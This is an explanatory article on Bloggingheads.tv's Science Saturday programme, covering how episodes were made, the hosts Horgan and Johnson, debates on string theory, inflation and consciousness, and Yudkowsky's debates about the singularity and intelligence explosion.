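# Science Saturday on Bloggingheads.tv and its debates about mind, the singularity and the limits of science

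## What was Science Saturday, and how did an episode work?

Science Saturday was the weekly science programme of Bloggingheads.tv, a website of long video conversations, usually between two people in different places. The programme was running by May 2007 and ended on 24 December 2011. Its usual hosts were two American science writers, John Horgan and George Johnson, and its guests included physicists, biologists, philosophers and other journalists. The speakers spent much of their time on questions at the edge of what science can answer. They argued about consciousness, string theory, whether medicine could defeat ageing, and the singularity, a hoped-for or feared point at which technology, usually smarter-than-human AI, changes the world so much that ordinary prediction fails.

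### The site

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched Bloggingheads.tv on 1 November 2005, and at first they were its only speakers. Kaus later stopped helping to run the site because he often linked to it in his own writing and wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A redesign in October 2006 let viewers comment on each conversation and argue in a forum.

In January 2007 Bob Rosencrans, the founding chairman of the American public-affairs network C-SPAN, and a loose group of other investors put money into the site. This paid for a rapid expansion, and the audience grew. Wright and Kaus had started out talking to each other, but eventually more than a thousand people appeared on the site, most of them journalists, academics, authors and political bloggers.

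On 24 October 2007, the opinion section of the New York Times website began showing selected clips from Bloggingheads. Plesser (2007), in *Bloggingheads*, reported that it would show three excerpts a week and printed a statement from David Shipley, who ran the paper's Op-Ed page and praised the site's "smart, funny, newsy and incisive online video debate". Plesser could not find out the financial terms. According to Adweek's *bloggingheads.tv, Times Sign Content-Sharing Agreement*, the first clip showed the political commentators David Corn and James Pinkerton debating religion in sports and politics. The arrangement put the format in front of Times readers, but it is weak evidence of how many of them saw Horgan and Johnson.

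Bloggingheads called each of these recorded conversations a "diavlog". Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who blogs against string theory, explained to a puzzled reader of his post *Percontations* that the site's staff had coined the word. Another reader added that it combines "dialog" with "vlog", which is short for "video blog".

### From phone call to web page

The science writer Carl Zimmer recorded conversations for the site from 2007 to 2009. His posts and those of the Caltech physicist Sean Carroll are the best evidence of how an episode came about.

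An episode began with an invitation, and in 2007 the hosts did at least some of the inviting. Horgan asked Zimmer, and Johnson asked Carroll. The speakers then chose their topics, sometimes with suggestions from their readers. In *From blogger to blogginghead*, posted two days before his first appearance, Zimmer (2007) told his readers that he and Horgan would record around midday on Friday and would take requests. Carroll also asked his readers for suggestions, because he and Johnson were both easygoing and needed something to disagree about.

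To record an episode, the two participants talked by telephone for about an hour while each filmed himself or herself at a computer. According to Carroll's post *John Horgan Challenges My Faith* (2007), they recorded with Apple's QuickTime software, typically on their own laptops. They could hear but not see each other. Afterwards both uploaded their files, and the site joined the two videos side by side.

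Episodes went online soon after recording. According to Bloggingheads.tv's *Science Saturday* (2008), Zimmer and Johnson recorded on Friday 9 May and the episode went up on Saturday 10 May. In the summer of 2009, an episode with both hosts was recorded on a Thursday and went up that Saturday.

The site put links under the video window to titled segments of a few minutes each, so that viewers could jump to a topic. The titles were often jokes or provocations. Edge's *Science Saturday* (2008) lists several from the early January 2008 episode, including "The soccer club theory of terrorism", "The trouble with relying on experts" and "Happiness is a burning bridge". When Zimmer's conversation with Horgan went up, the words "weird life" appeared directly above Zimmer's head, and in *Bloggingheads Is Up* (2007) he pretended to suspect Horgan of arranging it.

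The segment titles are weak evidence of what the speakers said. Woit noted in *John Horgan Discussion With George Johnson* that one segment of a March 2007 talk between the two was titled "String theory deemed load of crap!" Carroll, who watched the same talk, wrote in *String Theory is Losing the Public Debate* (2007) that Horgan was flatly against the theory, while Johnson allowed that it might be worthwhile and did not think himself qualified to judge.

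Viewers could also download the audio alone, embed the video on another website, or set start and stop times and share only the part between them. This suited bloggers, who could post a clip of an argument and continue it underneath.

People mainly liked the hour-long format. In *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* (2009), written as he left, Zimmer still praised the way it let people talk at length without squeezing their points into sound bites. He also liked the embedding feature. Carroll thought viewers learned something from seeing a speaker's face that they could not get from text. Participants also saw drawbacks, including the lack of pay. Zimmer needed time to get used to staring at a camera and pretending it was a human head, and crackly mobile phone connections made this harder. Carroll observed that good bloggers and writers are not necessarily engaging on video,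 and that viewers cannot skim a recording for the interesting parts as they can a page. The segment links helped with this, but viewers still had to trust the titles.

Mistakes were harder to correct in a video than in a blog post, where the writer can strike out a wrong sentence and put the correct one beside it. Zimmer instead invited his readers to check his facts in the comments. Any correction was therefore on a different page from the error, and anyone who watched an embedded copy elsewhere would probably miss it. This mattered because the programme was a long, wide-ranging conversation with no text to check beforehand. That week, Horgan and Zimmer spent an hour discussing parasites, extraterrestrial life and hype in science.

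The astronomer Julianne Dalcanton was somewhat uneasy about the permanence for a more personal reason. After a Bloggingheads talk with the science writer Jennifer Ouellette, Dalcanton (2008) wrote in *Yakkity-Yak* that strangers could replay her remarks indefinitely and commenters could discuss her hair and her choice of words. She had in fact said "spurious" when she meant "serendipitous".

### The hosts and their guests

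Horgan came to the programme from magazine journalism, having been a senior writer at Scientific American from 1986 to 1997. According to Edge's *John Horgan*, he went on to run the Center for Science Writings at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. He was best known for his first book, *The End of Science*, in which he argued that the great scientific discoveries are behind us. He has kept writing about the same subjects since the programme ended. Scientific American lists two books that he self-published online, *Mind-Body Problems* (2018) and *My Quantum Experiment* (2023).

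Johnson was a newspaperman. According to his résumé, *George Johnson*, he worked as a reporter in Albuquerque and Minneapolis, then spent nearly eight years as an editor on The New York Times's Week in Review section. From January 1995 he wrote for the paper on contract from Santa Fe, New Mexico. His books, listed in Edge's *George Johnson*, cover artificial intelligence (*Machinery of the Mind*), memory, the search for order in science and religion, quantum computing, and the life of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He was also science writer in residence at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, according to SFI Press' *George Johnson*, and he drew on that stay in at least two of his 2007 conversations. Neither man was a working scientist, but both had spent their careers interviewing scientists, and the programme let them give their own opinions of what they had heard.

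By August 2009 a third person, David Killoren, was in charge of the Science Saturday conversations, according to *Bye to Bloggingheads* (2009), the post in which Carroll explained why he would no longer appear.

In its first documented months the programme was mostly Horgan and Johnson talking to each other, as Carroll wrote in July 2007. The two were still doing it on 1 August 2009 (Bloggingheads.tv's *Science Saturday*, 2009) and 6 November 2010 (Bloggingheads.tv's *Science Saturday*, 2010). Around New Year they liked to discuss the annual question that the literary agent John Brockman puts to scientists and writers on his website, Edge, as they did in January 2008 and again a year later, when the question was what will change everything. A few transcribed lines in Johnson and Horgan's *Science Saturday* (2009) read like two friends comparing their holiday reading.

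On other Saturdays, one host talked with a guest. Johnson talked with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee in May 2007 and with Carroll in July. Woit reported in *Carroll and Johnson on Bloggingheads* that the July conversation moved from string theory to the role of blogs and what the physicists Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann might have done with a blog. The biologist and blogger PZ Myers also appeared in July, and Carroll had expected him to be paired with Horgan. Zimmer talked with Horgan on 29 September.

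Sometimes neither host took part. Zimmer started as a guest but was soon interviewing others, including the geneticist Craig Venter in October 2007 and, on another occasion, the palaeontologist Neil Shubin. On Saturday 11 July 2009 he talked with the journalist Chris Mooney about Mooney's book on scientific illiteracy. Zimmer (2009), in *Bloggingheads*, recalled a real disagreement over high school science teaching, which Zimmer thought was the best long-term remedy. Carroll and Ouellette, who are married, recorded a Valentine's Day edition about brains, films and whiteboards. In an undated note at Discover, Carroll credited the idea to "some marketing wizard". The edition was most likely from 2009, when 14 February fell on a Saturday.

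### First and last episodes

The date of the first Science Saturday is still unknown. The earliest page found with that name, Bloggingheads.tv's *Science Saturday* (2007), is for Johnson's talk with Blakeslee, which the site posted on 18 May 2007. That was a Friday, so the day of the week does not reliably identify an episode. Horgan and Johnson had discussed string theory on the site by 31 March, when Carroll posted about their conversation, but neither Carroll nor Woit called it Science Saturday. It may have been an early episode, or the name may have come later.

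A larger gap in the archive is that the pages for the May 2007, May 2008, August 2009 and November 2010 episodes list the speakers, the date and a link to the audio, but have no summary or list of segments. For such episodes, a reader has to learn the subject from the recording or from someone who wrote about it at the time. Posts by participants fill part of the gap, though they dwell on whatever the writer found interesting, annoying or embarrassing.

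The last Science Saturday appeared on 24 December 2011, but Horgan and Johnson continued their conversations under a new name, "Science Faction". In Bloggingheads.tv's *Science Faction* (2012), posted on Saturday 7 July, Horgan described bonding with his son over the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and the two men discussed whether physicists had really found the Higgs boson. They agreed that a theory of everything was far off in either case. The conversation resembles a Science Saturday episode in everything but name, but it should not count as one.

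On 27 April 2022 Wright announced that Bloggingheads was ending and that its remaining programmes would move to their own platforms. In November 2026 the website was still listing new conversations from Wright's show, Nonzero, many of them about AI.

### Science on the rest of the site

Bloggingheads also ran science conversations outside Science Saturday. The Templeton Foundation sponsored a separate strand, Percontations, on cosmology and other large questions. Woit complained about one conversation in which the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and the string theorist Clifford Johnson defended the idea that string theory allows a vast range of possible universes. He added that Carroll and the physicist Mark Trodden had recently discussed similar matters on the site without Templeton's money. Percontations also carried the 2009 conversation between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Eliezer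 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which researched smarter-than-human AI.

An episode with a Science Saturday host was not always a Science Saturday episode. Horgan's talk with the nuclear-power blogger Rod Adams on Wednesday 16 March 2011 went out under the site's general name (Bloggingheads.tv, 2011). Some participants did not distinguish the series from the site. Dalcanton wrote only that she had recorded something for Bloggingheads, and Zimmer called his Saturday talk with Mooney an episode of Bloggingheads.

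The site's staff used the distinction at least once to defend themselves. In August 2009 Zimmer objected to a friendly interview with Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design. Biologists reject intelligent design, the claim that only a designer can explain some features of life. One of the answers Zimmer got was that the interview did not count because somebody else had produced it, on a weekday. He was not persuaded, and within days he and Carroll had both left.

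## What did the hosts and guests say about consciousness and the limits of science?

Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that if the great discoveries are behind us, later work will mostly fill in details. Many scientists disliked this thesis. Steve Mirsky interviewed him for *The Encyclopedia of Life; and the End of John Horgan's Pessimism*, a May 2007 Scientific American podcast. By then Horgan had become "a little more upbeat", but he still thought the scientific picture of the universe's origin and basic laws was broadly in place. He saw plenty of room for applied science, such as better cancer treatments.

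As part of his thesis, Horgan also argued that some ambitious theorists turn to theories that no experiment can test, which he calls "ironic science". In a comment under Carroll's *String Theory is Losing the Public Debate*, he described it as closer to philosophy or even literature than to real science, and said that nobody should take it literally.

In *The End of Physics?*, Horgan recalls that the physicist Philip Anderson coined the word "Horganism" for unwarranted pessimism about science that might fulfil itself. The worry is that if talented students believe the great discoveries are over, they will go elsewhere, and fewer discoveries will come. In Backreaction's *Book review* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that merely mentioning Horgan's name on Twitter or Facebook still attracted hostility.

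The main objection is that a theory nobody can test today may become testable later. The computer scientist John McCarthy raised it after Horgan called string theory untestable in a New York Times opinion piece. McCarthy replied that string theorists regard this as a blemish they hope to fix. Woit, who quoted the reply in *Edgy Attacks on Horgan*, found it bizarre. McCarthy was right about the logic, but a hope of future tests does not help anyone judge whether a theory will ever have evidence.

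Horgan's thesis is also hard to test, because he can describe almost any new finding as a detail or an application unless he says in advance what would count against it. He did specify this at least once, in a bet with the physicist Michio Kaku.

### The string theory episode of March 2007

String theorists propose that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, and they hope to use this idea to unite gravity with quantum mechanics. The strings would be far too small for any existing accelerator to detect.

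Horgan and Johnson discussed string theory in March 2007, the day after the physicists Brian Greene and Lawrence Krauss debated it publicly at the Smithsonian in Washington. A Physics Forums member, marcus, gives this timing in *Bloggingheads conversation re string-think*. Discover's blog post *String theory theology* reports that Horgan called string theory pseudoscience and compared it to theology. The blogger had enjoyed the physicist Lee Smolin's book-length attack on the theory, but thought Horgan was making a caricature of himself.

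According to Woit, both hosts also took the Smithsonian debate as a bad sign for the theory. Carroll replied that a public debate shows only that a question is unresolved and that people care about it. He pointed out that people debate evolution in public too. Horgan then explained in the comments that he had meant only that the debate's jokey tone, as one online report described it, suggested to him that neither man took strings seriously. Carroll attributed the tone to two friends enjoying an event that the Smithsonian had organised to interest people in particle physics. Horgan was relying on a report of the speakers' mood, which is weak evidence for judging a theory.

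Johnson's doubts drew on his stay at the Kavli Institute in the autumn of 2006, when the string theorists there were worried about bad publicity. When he remarked during a session he ran there that surely nobody would call Smolin a crackpot, the physicist Mark Srednicki raised his hand. Woit thought string theorists should worry more about losing Johnson, who had long been sympathetic to their work, than about Horgan, who enjoyed being provocative.

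Carroll agreed with the critics that string theory had no empirical support, but he thought there were good reasons to expect something like it in a final theory of quantum gravity. He scolded string theorists for not explaining those reasons to the public. One of his commenters noticed that Horgan's complaint applied to every attempt to unite quantum mechanics with relativity, so Horgan would attack a rival of string theory on the same grounds if physicists switched to one. Horgan would probably have agreed, since his bet covered all such theories.

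Carroll made his case to Johnson in an episode on 14 July, according to Preposterous Universe's *Blog Go the Heads* (2007). He defended the "landscape", the idea that string theory permits a vast number of different universes, arguing that the world may really be like that. Woit complained in *Carroll and Johnson on Bloggingheads* that nobody raised the main problem, that the landscape showed no sign of yielding predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. Horgan's thesis is strongest here, because if a theory permits nearly any universe, physicists can learn little about whether it is true by observing ours.

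### Inflation and indirect evidence

Shortly before Carroll's appearance, Horgan went further in another episode with Johnson, when he discussed cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second. According to Carroll's *John Horgan Challenges My Faith*, Horgan moved smoothly from claiming that the evidence for inflation is purely circumstantial to claiming that inflation is no longer a legitimate theory. Carroll accepted the first claim but called the second "completely crazy".

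He granted that the evidence for inflation was indirect and would probably stay so for a while even if inflation had happened, and that the theory might be false. But it was still by far the leading account of the early universe, because it had solved existing problems in cosmology and made predictions that came true.

One of the old problems was that opposite sides of the sky have almost the same temperature, although in the standard picture light had never had time to travel between them. If the universe inflated, those regions were once close enough to even out. Inflation also implies a particular pattern of slight temperature differences in the oldest light, and satellites later measured such a pattern when they could have found a different one.

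Horgan's inference fails because indirect evidence can strongly support or undermine a theory, as long as the theory rules out some observations. Kaku had made a similar point in 2002, noting that nobody has visited the Sun, yet physicists know from its light that it contains hydrogen.

Horgan had a better argument available, which is that inflation's successes mean much less if theorists can adjust it to fit whatever astronomers observe. This objection applies whether or not the evidence is direct. Some cosmologists did have doubts about inflation. In January 2008 Paul Steinhardt, who had helped to develop it, wrote on Edge that he now felt compelled to seek a new explanation "that may or may not incorporate inflation", as quoted in Preposterous Universe's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008). Steinhardt still considered inflation a candidate, but Horgan apparently did not.

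### The bet with Kaku

In 2002, Horgan bet Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for superstring theory, membrane theory or any other unified theory of all the forces of nature. Each put up $1,000 through Long Bets, which gives the winnings to a charity the winner chooses. *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* (Horgan, 2019) reprints both men's original arguments.

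Horgan reasoned that Nobel judges insist on experimental proof, and that probing the scale of strings would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around. Kaku replied that physicists needed only "echoes" of the theory. He said the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might find the heavier partner particles that string theorists expected, or gravitational-wave detectors might reveal small corrections to Einstein's theory of gravity. Kaku also thought that someone might settle the matter with pure mathematics.

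By 2019 the collider had found no partner particles, and the detectors had recorded colliding black holes but no departure from Einstein's theory. That year's Nobel Prize in Physics, the last before the deadline, went to work on cosmology and to the discovery of the first planet around a Sun-like star. Physics World's *Michio Kaku loses superstring Nobel bet* (2019) reported that Kaku had lost, and the $2,000 went to the Nature Conservancy.

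It was Horgan's second win of this kind. In 1994 he had bet the physicist Michael Riordan a case of California wine that Andrei Linde would not win a Nobel Prize for his work on cosmic inflation by the end of the century.

These wins are weaker evidence about the theories than they seem. During the July 2007 episode, Horgan suggested that Johnson challenge Carroll to a similar bet, and Carroll explained on his blog why he would refuse. He took even-money bets only on outcomes he thought at least 75% likely, and he suspected that a Nobel for quantum gravity by 2020 was less than 50% likely. Carroll therefore expected Horgan to be right about the prize but still thought string theory promising, so the outcome could not settle their disagreement.

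Smolin, whom Horgan had first wanted as his opponent, had objected to using the Nobel Prize as the measure. He also disputed Horgan's claim that physicists lacked even good ideas for getting evidence. In a reply that Horgan added to his column, Smolin explained that some models of quantum gravity predict tiny violations of a symmetry central to Einstein's relativity. Astronomers can look for these in the light of very distant explosions called gamma-ray bursts. Over the following 15 years, their observations ruled out some of the models. These results are good evidence against the sweeping version of Horgan's thesis, that the whole search for a theory of quantum gravity lies beyond experiment, but they do not help string theory.

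Horgan also predicted in 2002 that fewer smart young physicists would join the search for a unified theory. In 2019 he admitted he was not sure this had happened yet.

### Johnson's maps

Johnson's scepticism was milder than Horgan's but broader. On 19 September 2008, in the week the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Horgan and Johnson (2008) talked about an Edge essay by Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events. Taleb had discussed power laws, which describe quantities with many small values and a few enormous ones. Johnson took Taleb to mean that such mathematics gave people a way to think about financial markets but did not explain how they work.

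Johnson found this refreshing and applied it to the ultimate questions about the universe. He said that scientists have wonderful tools but "you can't mistake the map for the reality", and Horgan replied that "we're all bozos on this bus".

Johnson and Horgan agreed that human understanding has limits, but Johnson's remark doesn't support Horgan's claim that some theories are not science. If every theory is a map, string theory is one that nobody has yet managed to test. That is a reason to trust it less than general relativity, but it is consistent with Johnson's view in 2007 that string theory might still be worthwhile.

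In their Science Faction conversation of July 2012, the two agreed more. According to the Bloggingheads.tv summary, they argued together against physicists who try to explain how something can come from nothing, and wondered what bright young people would study with physics in crisis.

### The hard problem and the Chalmers episode

The limits of science came up in a different form when the subject was the mind. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. He gave an example in an interview with Horgan (2015), *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*. When Chalmers was ten he got glasses, and the world suddenly looked deeper. He roughly understood how the brain combines signals from two eyes and why this would help him catch a ball, but he did not understand why it should also make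 the world look so vivid. Explaining how it helps him catch a ball is one of what Chalmers calls the easy problems, which concern what the brain does.

Horgan had interviewed Chalmers for Bloggingheads some years earlier. They discussed free will, mysticism and research on psychedelic drugs. The full 77-minute recording was online by 7 October 2007, when Man Without Qualities' *Dave Chalmers interview* (2007) linked to it. The best account of the conversation is Psybertron's *David Chalmers Interview*, by a viewer named Ian.

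According to Ian, Chalmers played down the hard problem as the obvious claim that a theory of consciousness misses the point if it leaves out subjective experience. Chalmers thought many brain-based approaches could make progress only on behaviour. He was also interested in the idea that information is fundamental and underlies both the physical world and experience.

Viewers argued about this in the comments. Ian sided with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and thought subjective consciousness simply arises from lower-level processes once they are complex enough. On that view, scientists who solved all the easy problems would have nothing left to explain. Another viewer, Glenn, asked how treating information rather than matter as the basis of reality brought anyone closer to an answer. This is a good question because calling information fundamental does not explain why it should come with experience.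 Chalmers's remarks in 2015 suggest a partial reply. Physicists also have to accept some basic principles without seeing why they must hold, and a theory of consciousness might rest on principles of the same kind.

Horgan and Chalmers disagreed more openly about whether everyday reality might be an illusion or a simulation. Horgan worried that the idea led to nihilism. Glenn said Horgan had met people who believed it and took no moral responsibility for their actions, and that he considered it an adolescent conjecture with no evidence. Chalmers answered that reality is still reality, even if people are mistaken about its nature. The lack of evidence is a better objection than the bad behaviour of some believers, which does not show that the idea is false. Horgan also objected to string theory for its lack of evidence.

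It could also count against theories of consciousness, because nobody can measure experience directly. In 2015, Chalmers wished for a "consciousness meter" that could be pointed at a person, a dog or a flower. Without one, researchers can check people's reports and brain activity, but they can't check whether a flower feels anything.

Science Saturday returned to the subject of the mind on 1 March 2008, when Zimmer talked with Michael Gazzaniga, a founder of cognitive neuroscience who had studied patients with surgically divided brains. In *Smart drugs, constructed selves, and the tip of my nose*, Zimmer (2008) listed the self, free will and "the two minds that coexist in our skulls" among their topics.

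### Horgan changes his mind

Around New Year 2008, Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. Horgan and Johnson discussed their answers in an episode that Edge listed on 4 January, and one segment was titled "John softens his pessimism about neuroscience". Horgan's written contribution to Edge, *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (Horgan, 2008), supports the segment's title. He wrote that a decade earlier he had been a "mysterian", someone who thinks that nobody will ever explain how the brain produces the mind.

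Better technology for recording from living brains, including implanted electrodes that exchange signals with thousands of neurons, changed his mind. He was now cautiously optimistic that within a few decades scientists would decipher the "neural code", the rules by which electrical pulses in the brain become perceptions, memories and thoughts.

This was a smaller change of view than the segment title suggests. A neural code might let scientists predict from brain activity that someone is seeing red, and still not explain why seeing red feels like anything. Horgan knew this and expected the code to leave many people unsatisfied. He compared it to quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it works. "If we can control our minds," he asked, "who cares if we still cannot comprehend them?" Chalmers would care, because the missing explanation is the hard problem. But Horgan was applying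 the same standard to neuroscience as to physics, where he accepted quantum mechanics and rejected string theory because only quantum mechanics had proved itself in experiments.

The next year's question was what would change everything, which called for predictions of the kind of discovery Horgan doubted. But the transcribed part of the January 2009 episode ends before either host answers it. Horgan only describes the contributors as mostly scientists, with some "quasi-scientist pundits".

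Horgan later wrote in *The End of Physics?* that he had become more upbeat about the future of physics too over the last few years, and that he had always felt a little embarrassed about pontificating on the subject. In May 2026, thirty years after his book appeared, he discussed it again on a Flux podcast, *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026). The podcast's introduction described string theory, chaos theory and quantum theories of consciousness as radical ideas that had failed to produce anything testable.

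## How did the guests argue about artificial intelligence and the singularity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the central figure in the main arguments about AI on Bloggingheads. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2008 and 2010 he debated AI with Horgan, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. In 2009 he also talked with Scott Aaronson on the Percontations strand. For several of these conversations, the best evidence of what the speakers said comes from viewers' comments. Many of those viewers read Yudkowsky's blog and were inclined to take his side.

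### Horgan and the "rapture for nerds"

Yudkowsky told his readers about his conversation with Horgan on Saturday 7 June 2008. The day and the host suggest it was a Science Saturday episode.

That month Horgan also published an essay on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The best-known enthusiast was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He predicted human-level AI by 2030 and machines far beyond human intelligence by 2045, according to *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post from that November.

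Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, wrote that at 54 he would love to believe the singularity was near. But most versions of it began with brain-boosting chips, and he thought enthusiasts underestimated the brain's complexity. He granted that neuroscience was thriving, since membership of the Society for Neuroscience had grown from 500 in 1970 to almost 40,000, but he did not think it had produced the understanding that Kurzweil's plans required. The paper's abstract cites the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who said that every brain is unique and constantly changes with experience. If so, engineers could not learn to read one brain and then use the same code to read everyone else's.

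Horgan later updated the essay as Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, where he stated more directly that nobody will merge minds with machines, or upload a mind to a computer, without first cracking the neural code. Yet in January 2008 he hoped scientists would crack it within a few decades, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 was also a few decades away. Horgan could still reject the forecast without contradicting himself, because engineers might know the code and be unable to copy a mind, but he and Kurzweil were closer on neuroscience than his tone suggested.

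Horgan also objected that the singularity resembles a religion. *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes him calling it "a kind of rapture for nerds". A viewer of the June conversation reported that Horgan made the same charge there, and warned Yudkowsky that he would hear it again. Horgan went further in a 2009 essay, "Science Cult". Zimmer, who quoted the essay in Scientific American, found it devastating and went to see the singularity's followers for himself.

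In the introduction to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a written interview from 2016, Horgan recalled that his 2008 talk with Yudkowsky "didn't go well" because he had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

In the interview, Yudkowsky listed his differences with Kurzweil. He did not think anyone could use Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI would arrive, because AI is a software problem. He did not expect the first superhuman intelligence to come from merging people with machines. He also denied that things would turn out well by default. He had already criticised Kurzweil's optimism and use of Moore's law in a 2008 comment on Aaronson's blog.

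The mix-up mattered because Horgan's point about the brain is a strong objection to uploading but a weak one to Yudkowsky's view. Copying a mind requires knowing how the brain stores it, while building software that solves problems may not. When Horgan asked in 2016 whether people could create superintelligence without knowing how brains work, Yudkowsky compared it to building an aeroplane without being an expert on birds. The builder needs a general idea of how wings push on air, but not the biology. The analogy could not show that AI would work the same way, but it did show that Horgan needed a further argument.

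Yudkowsky replied to the religion charge, also in 2016, that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people will be escapist whether or not superintelligence is possible, so their escapism is poor evidence either way. He compared Horgan's reasoning to refusing to believe in goblins in the closet because only silly people believe in them, when the right method is to look in the closet.

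He was right that believers' motives do not affect what a machine will do, but motives matter when a forecast rests largely on the forecaster's own judgement. Kurzweil took hundreds of supplements a day in the hope of living until the singularity, which is a reason to be wary of his predicted dates for it. Yudkowsky is harder to suspect of wishful thinking, because he thought the most likely outcome was a catastrophe.

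### The intelligence explosion in numbers

In the interview Yudkowsky also explained what would determine whether an AI's improvements to itself keep growing. Suppose an AI can do the work that people do in making AI smarter. It improves itself, and its added intelligence lets it find a further improvement, *k* times as large as the last. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements snowball into what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. If *k* is less than 1, the process fizzles out.

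If the first improvement has size 1, the total after *n* rounds is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹. The table gives the totals for three values of *k*.

| Rounds | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |

A modest difference in *k* determines whether the total levels off or grows without limit. With *k* at 0.8, it approaches 5 but stays below it however long the AI works. With *k* at 1.2, it reaches about 26 after ten rounds and keeps growing.

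The arithmetic doesn't determine the value of *k* or whether it stays the same. If *k* were 1.2 for ten rounds and then fell to 0.8 because the easy improvements had run out, the total would level off at about 47. The sum also leaves out time. A round might take an afternoon, or years if the AI has to wait for new chips or slow experiments.

Yudkowsky therefore needed outside evidence about *k*, and offered several pieces. Chess programs did not hit diminishing returns when they passed the best human players. Human ancestors became much cleverer than chimpanzees without exponentially larger brains, and the mathematician John von Neumann's head was not exponentially larger than anyone else's. Nerve signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, so the brain's hardware is far from the physical limit, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think its software was any closer.

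These are good reasons to think that machines can become much more intelligent than people, but weaker evidence that *k* is above 1. People improved the chess programs, which did not get better at programming as they got better at chess. Natural selection did not get smarter as it produced smarter apes. Neither case includes the feedback on which an explosion depends. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the debate was not simple and referred readers to his longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

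### Lanier and the paperclip

Yudkowsky's conversation with Lanier ran for almost 85 minutes and was online by Sunday 2 November 2008. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence*, posted that day, lists topics including whether people are machines, what is wrong with IQ tests, the "ideology" of AI research, and "Microsoft's Clippy as pure expression of AI culture". The series isn't named there, so the conversation may or may not have been a Science Saturday episode.

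According to viewers, Lanier argued that people who believe in human-like AI tend to write bad software, so it is better to reject the belief. A programmer who thinks of the computer as a developing mind will let it interrupt and second-guess users who wanted a tool. Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office, for example, popped up to guess what the user was trying to do.

Lanier also compared belief in AI to religion. Yudkowsky took this to mean that he himself believed something false and asked Lanier what it was, but Lanier would not say. Many viewers found this evasive, and several objected that he kept laughing and citing his decades of experience instead of giving a reason.

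One viewer suggested, more charitably, that Lanier thought science works when there are many known facts and one unknown. On this view, people who tackle a question with too many unknowns are no longer doing science, even if their answer is right. If this is what Lanier meant, he was not accusing Yudkowsky of any particular false belief, so Yudkowsky's question had no answer. But the view also gave Lanier no grounds for saying that human-like AI was impossible.

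Yudkowsky asked whether a belief about AI was true, while Lanier cared about how it affected the people who held it. A belief can be true and still lead programmers to design annoying software. Lanier's claim about software could be tested by comparing products made by believers and sceptics, but Clippy is only one example, and plenty of people with no opinion about AI have also made bad products.

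Lanier seems to have held that nobody could explain consciousness in terms of simpler parts. Another viewer defended this position with an analogy, though he was not sure he agreed with it. Someone who cannot find three prime numbers that add up to some large odd number should assume they have not looked hard enough, but no three primes add up to North Dakota, because North Dakota is not a number. He suggested that scientific laws about objects may similarly not apply to consciousness, because consciousness is what perceives the objects.

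This position is coherent, but its defender still has to show that consciousness is like North Dakota. Even if it is, a computer could still write a good program or win at chess. Yudkowsky said afterwards that he had been too reluctant to interrupt and had ended up interviewing Lanier more than debating him.

### Pigliucci and simulated photosynthesis

The conversation with Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, appeared in May 2010 as "Science Saturday: The Great Singularity Debate". MIRI's *New Transcript*, which announced a volunteer transcription, describes the conversation as an attempt to examine the assumptions behind the singularity.

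According to a viewer's summary, Yudkowsky began with three definitions of "singularity". They were most likely the ones he had set out in an earlier essay and recommended to Aaronson's readers in 2008:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology improves along smooth exponential curves, so forecasters can extend the curves and predict roughly when things will happen. This is Kurzweil's version.
- **Event horizon.** Once minds smarter than ours exist, people cannot predict what comes next. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made this idea popular.
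- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI that can improve its own design sets off Good's chain of further improvements.

People who use "singularity" for all three ideas can easily contradict themselves. If the future is unpredictable once superhuman AI arrives, nobody can extend Kurzweil's curves past that date. An intelligence explosion does not depend on the curves and could begin after a long period of slow progress. By 2016 Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "singularity".

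The debate soon turned to whether a computer that simulates intelligence is really intelligent. According to the same viewer, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that can solve a wide enough range of problems has what people mean by intelligence. Pigliucci replied several times with the analogy that a scientist can simulate photosynthesis on a computer in every detail, but the simulation will not make any sugar.

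The analogy fails for intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. Sugar is a substance, and a plant can't use a description of it. Addition produces an answer, and a simulated calculator gives the same answer as a real one. Similarly, a simulated chess player's moves are chess moves. If a machine designs a better chip, engineers can build it whether or not they call the machine's thinking "simulated".

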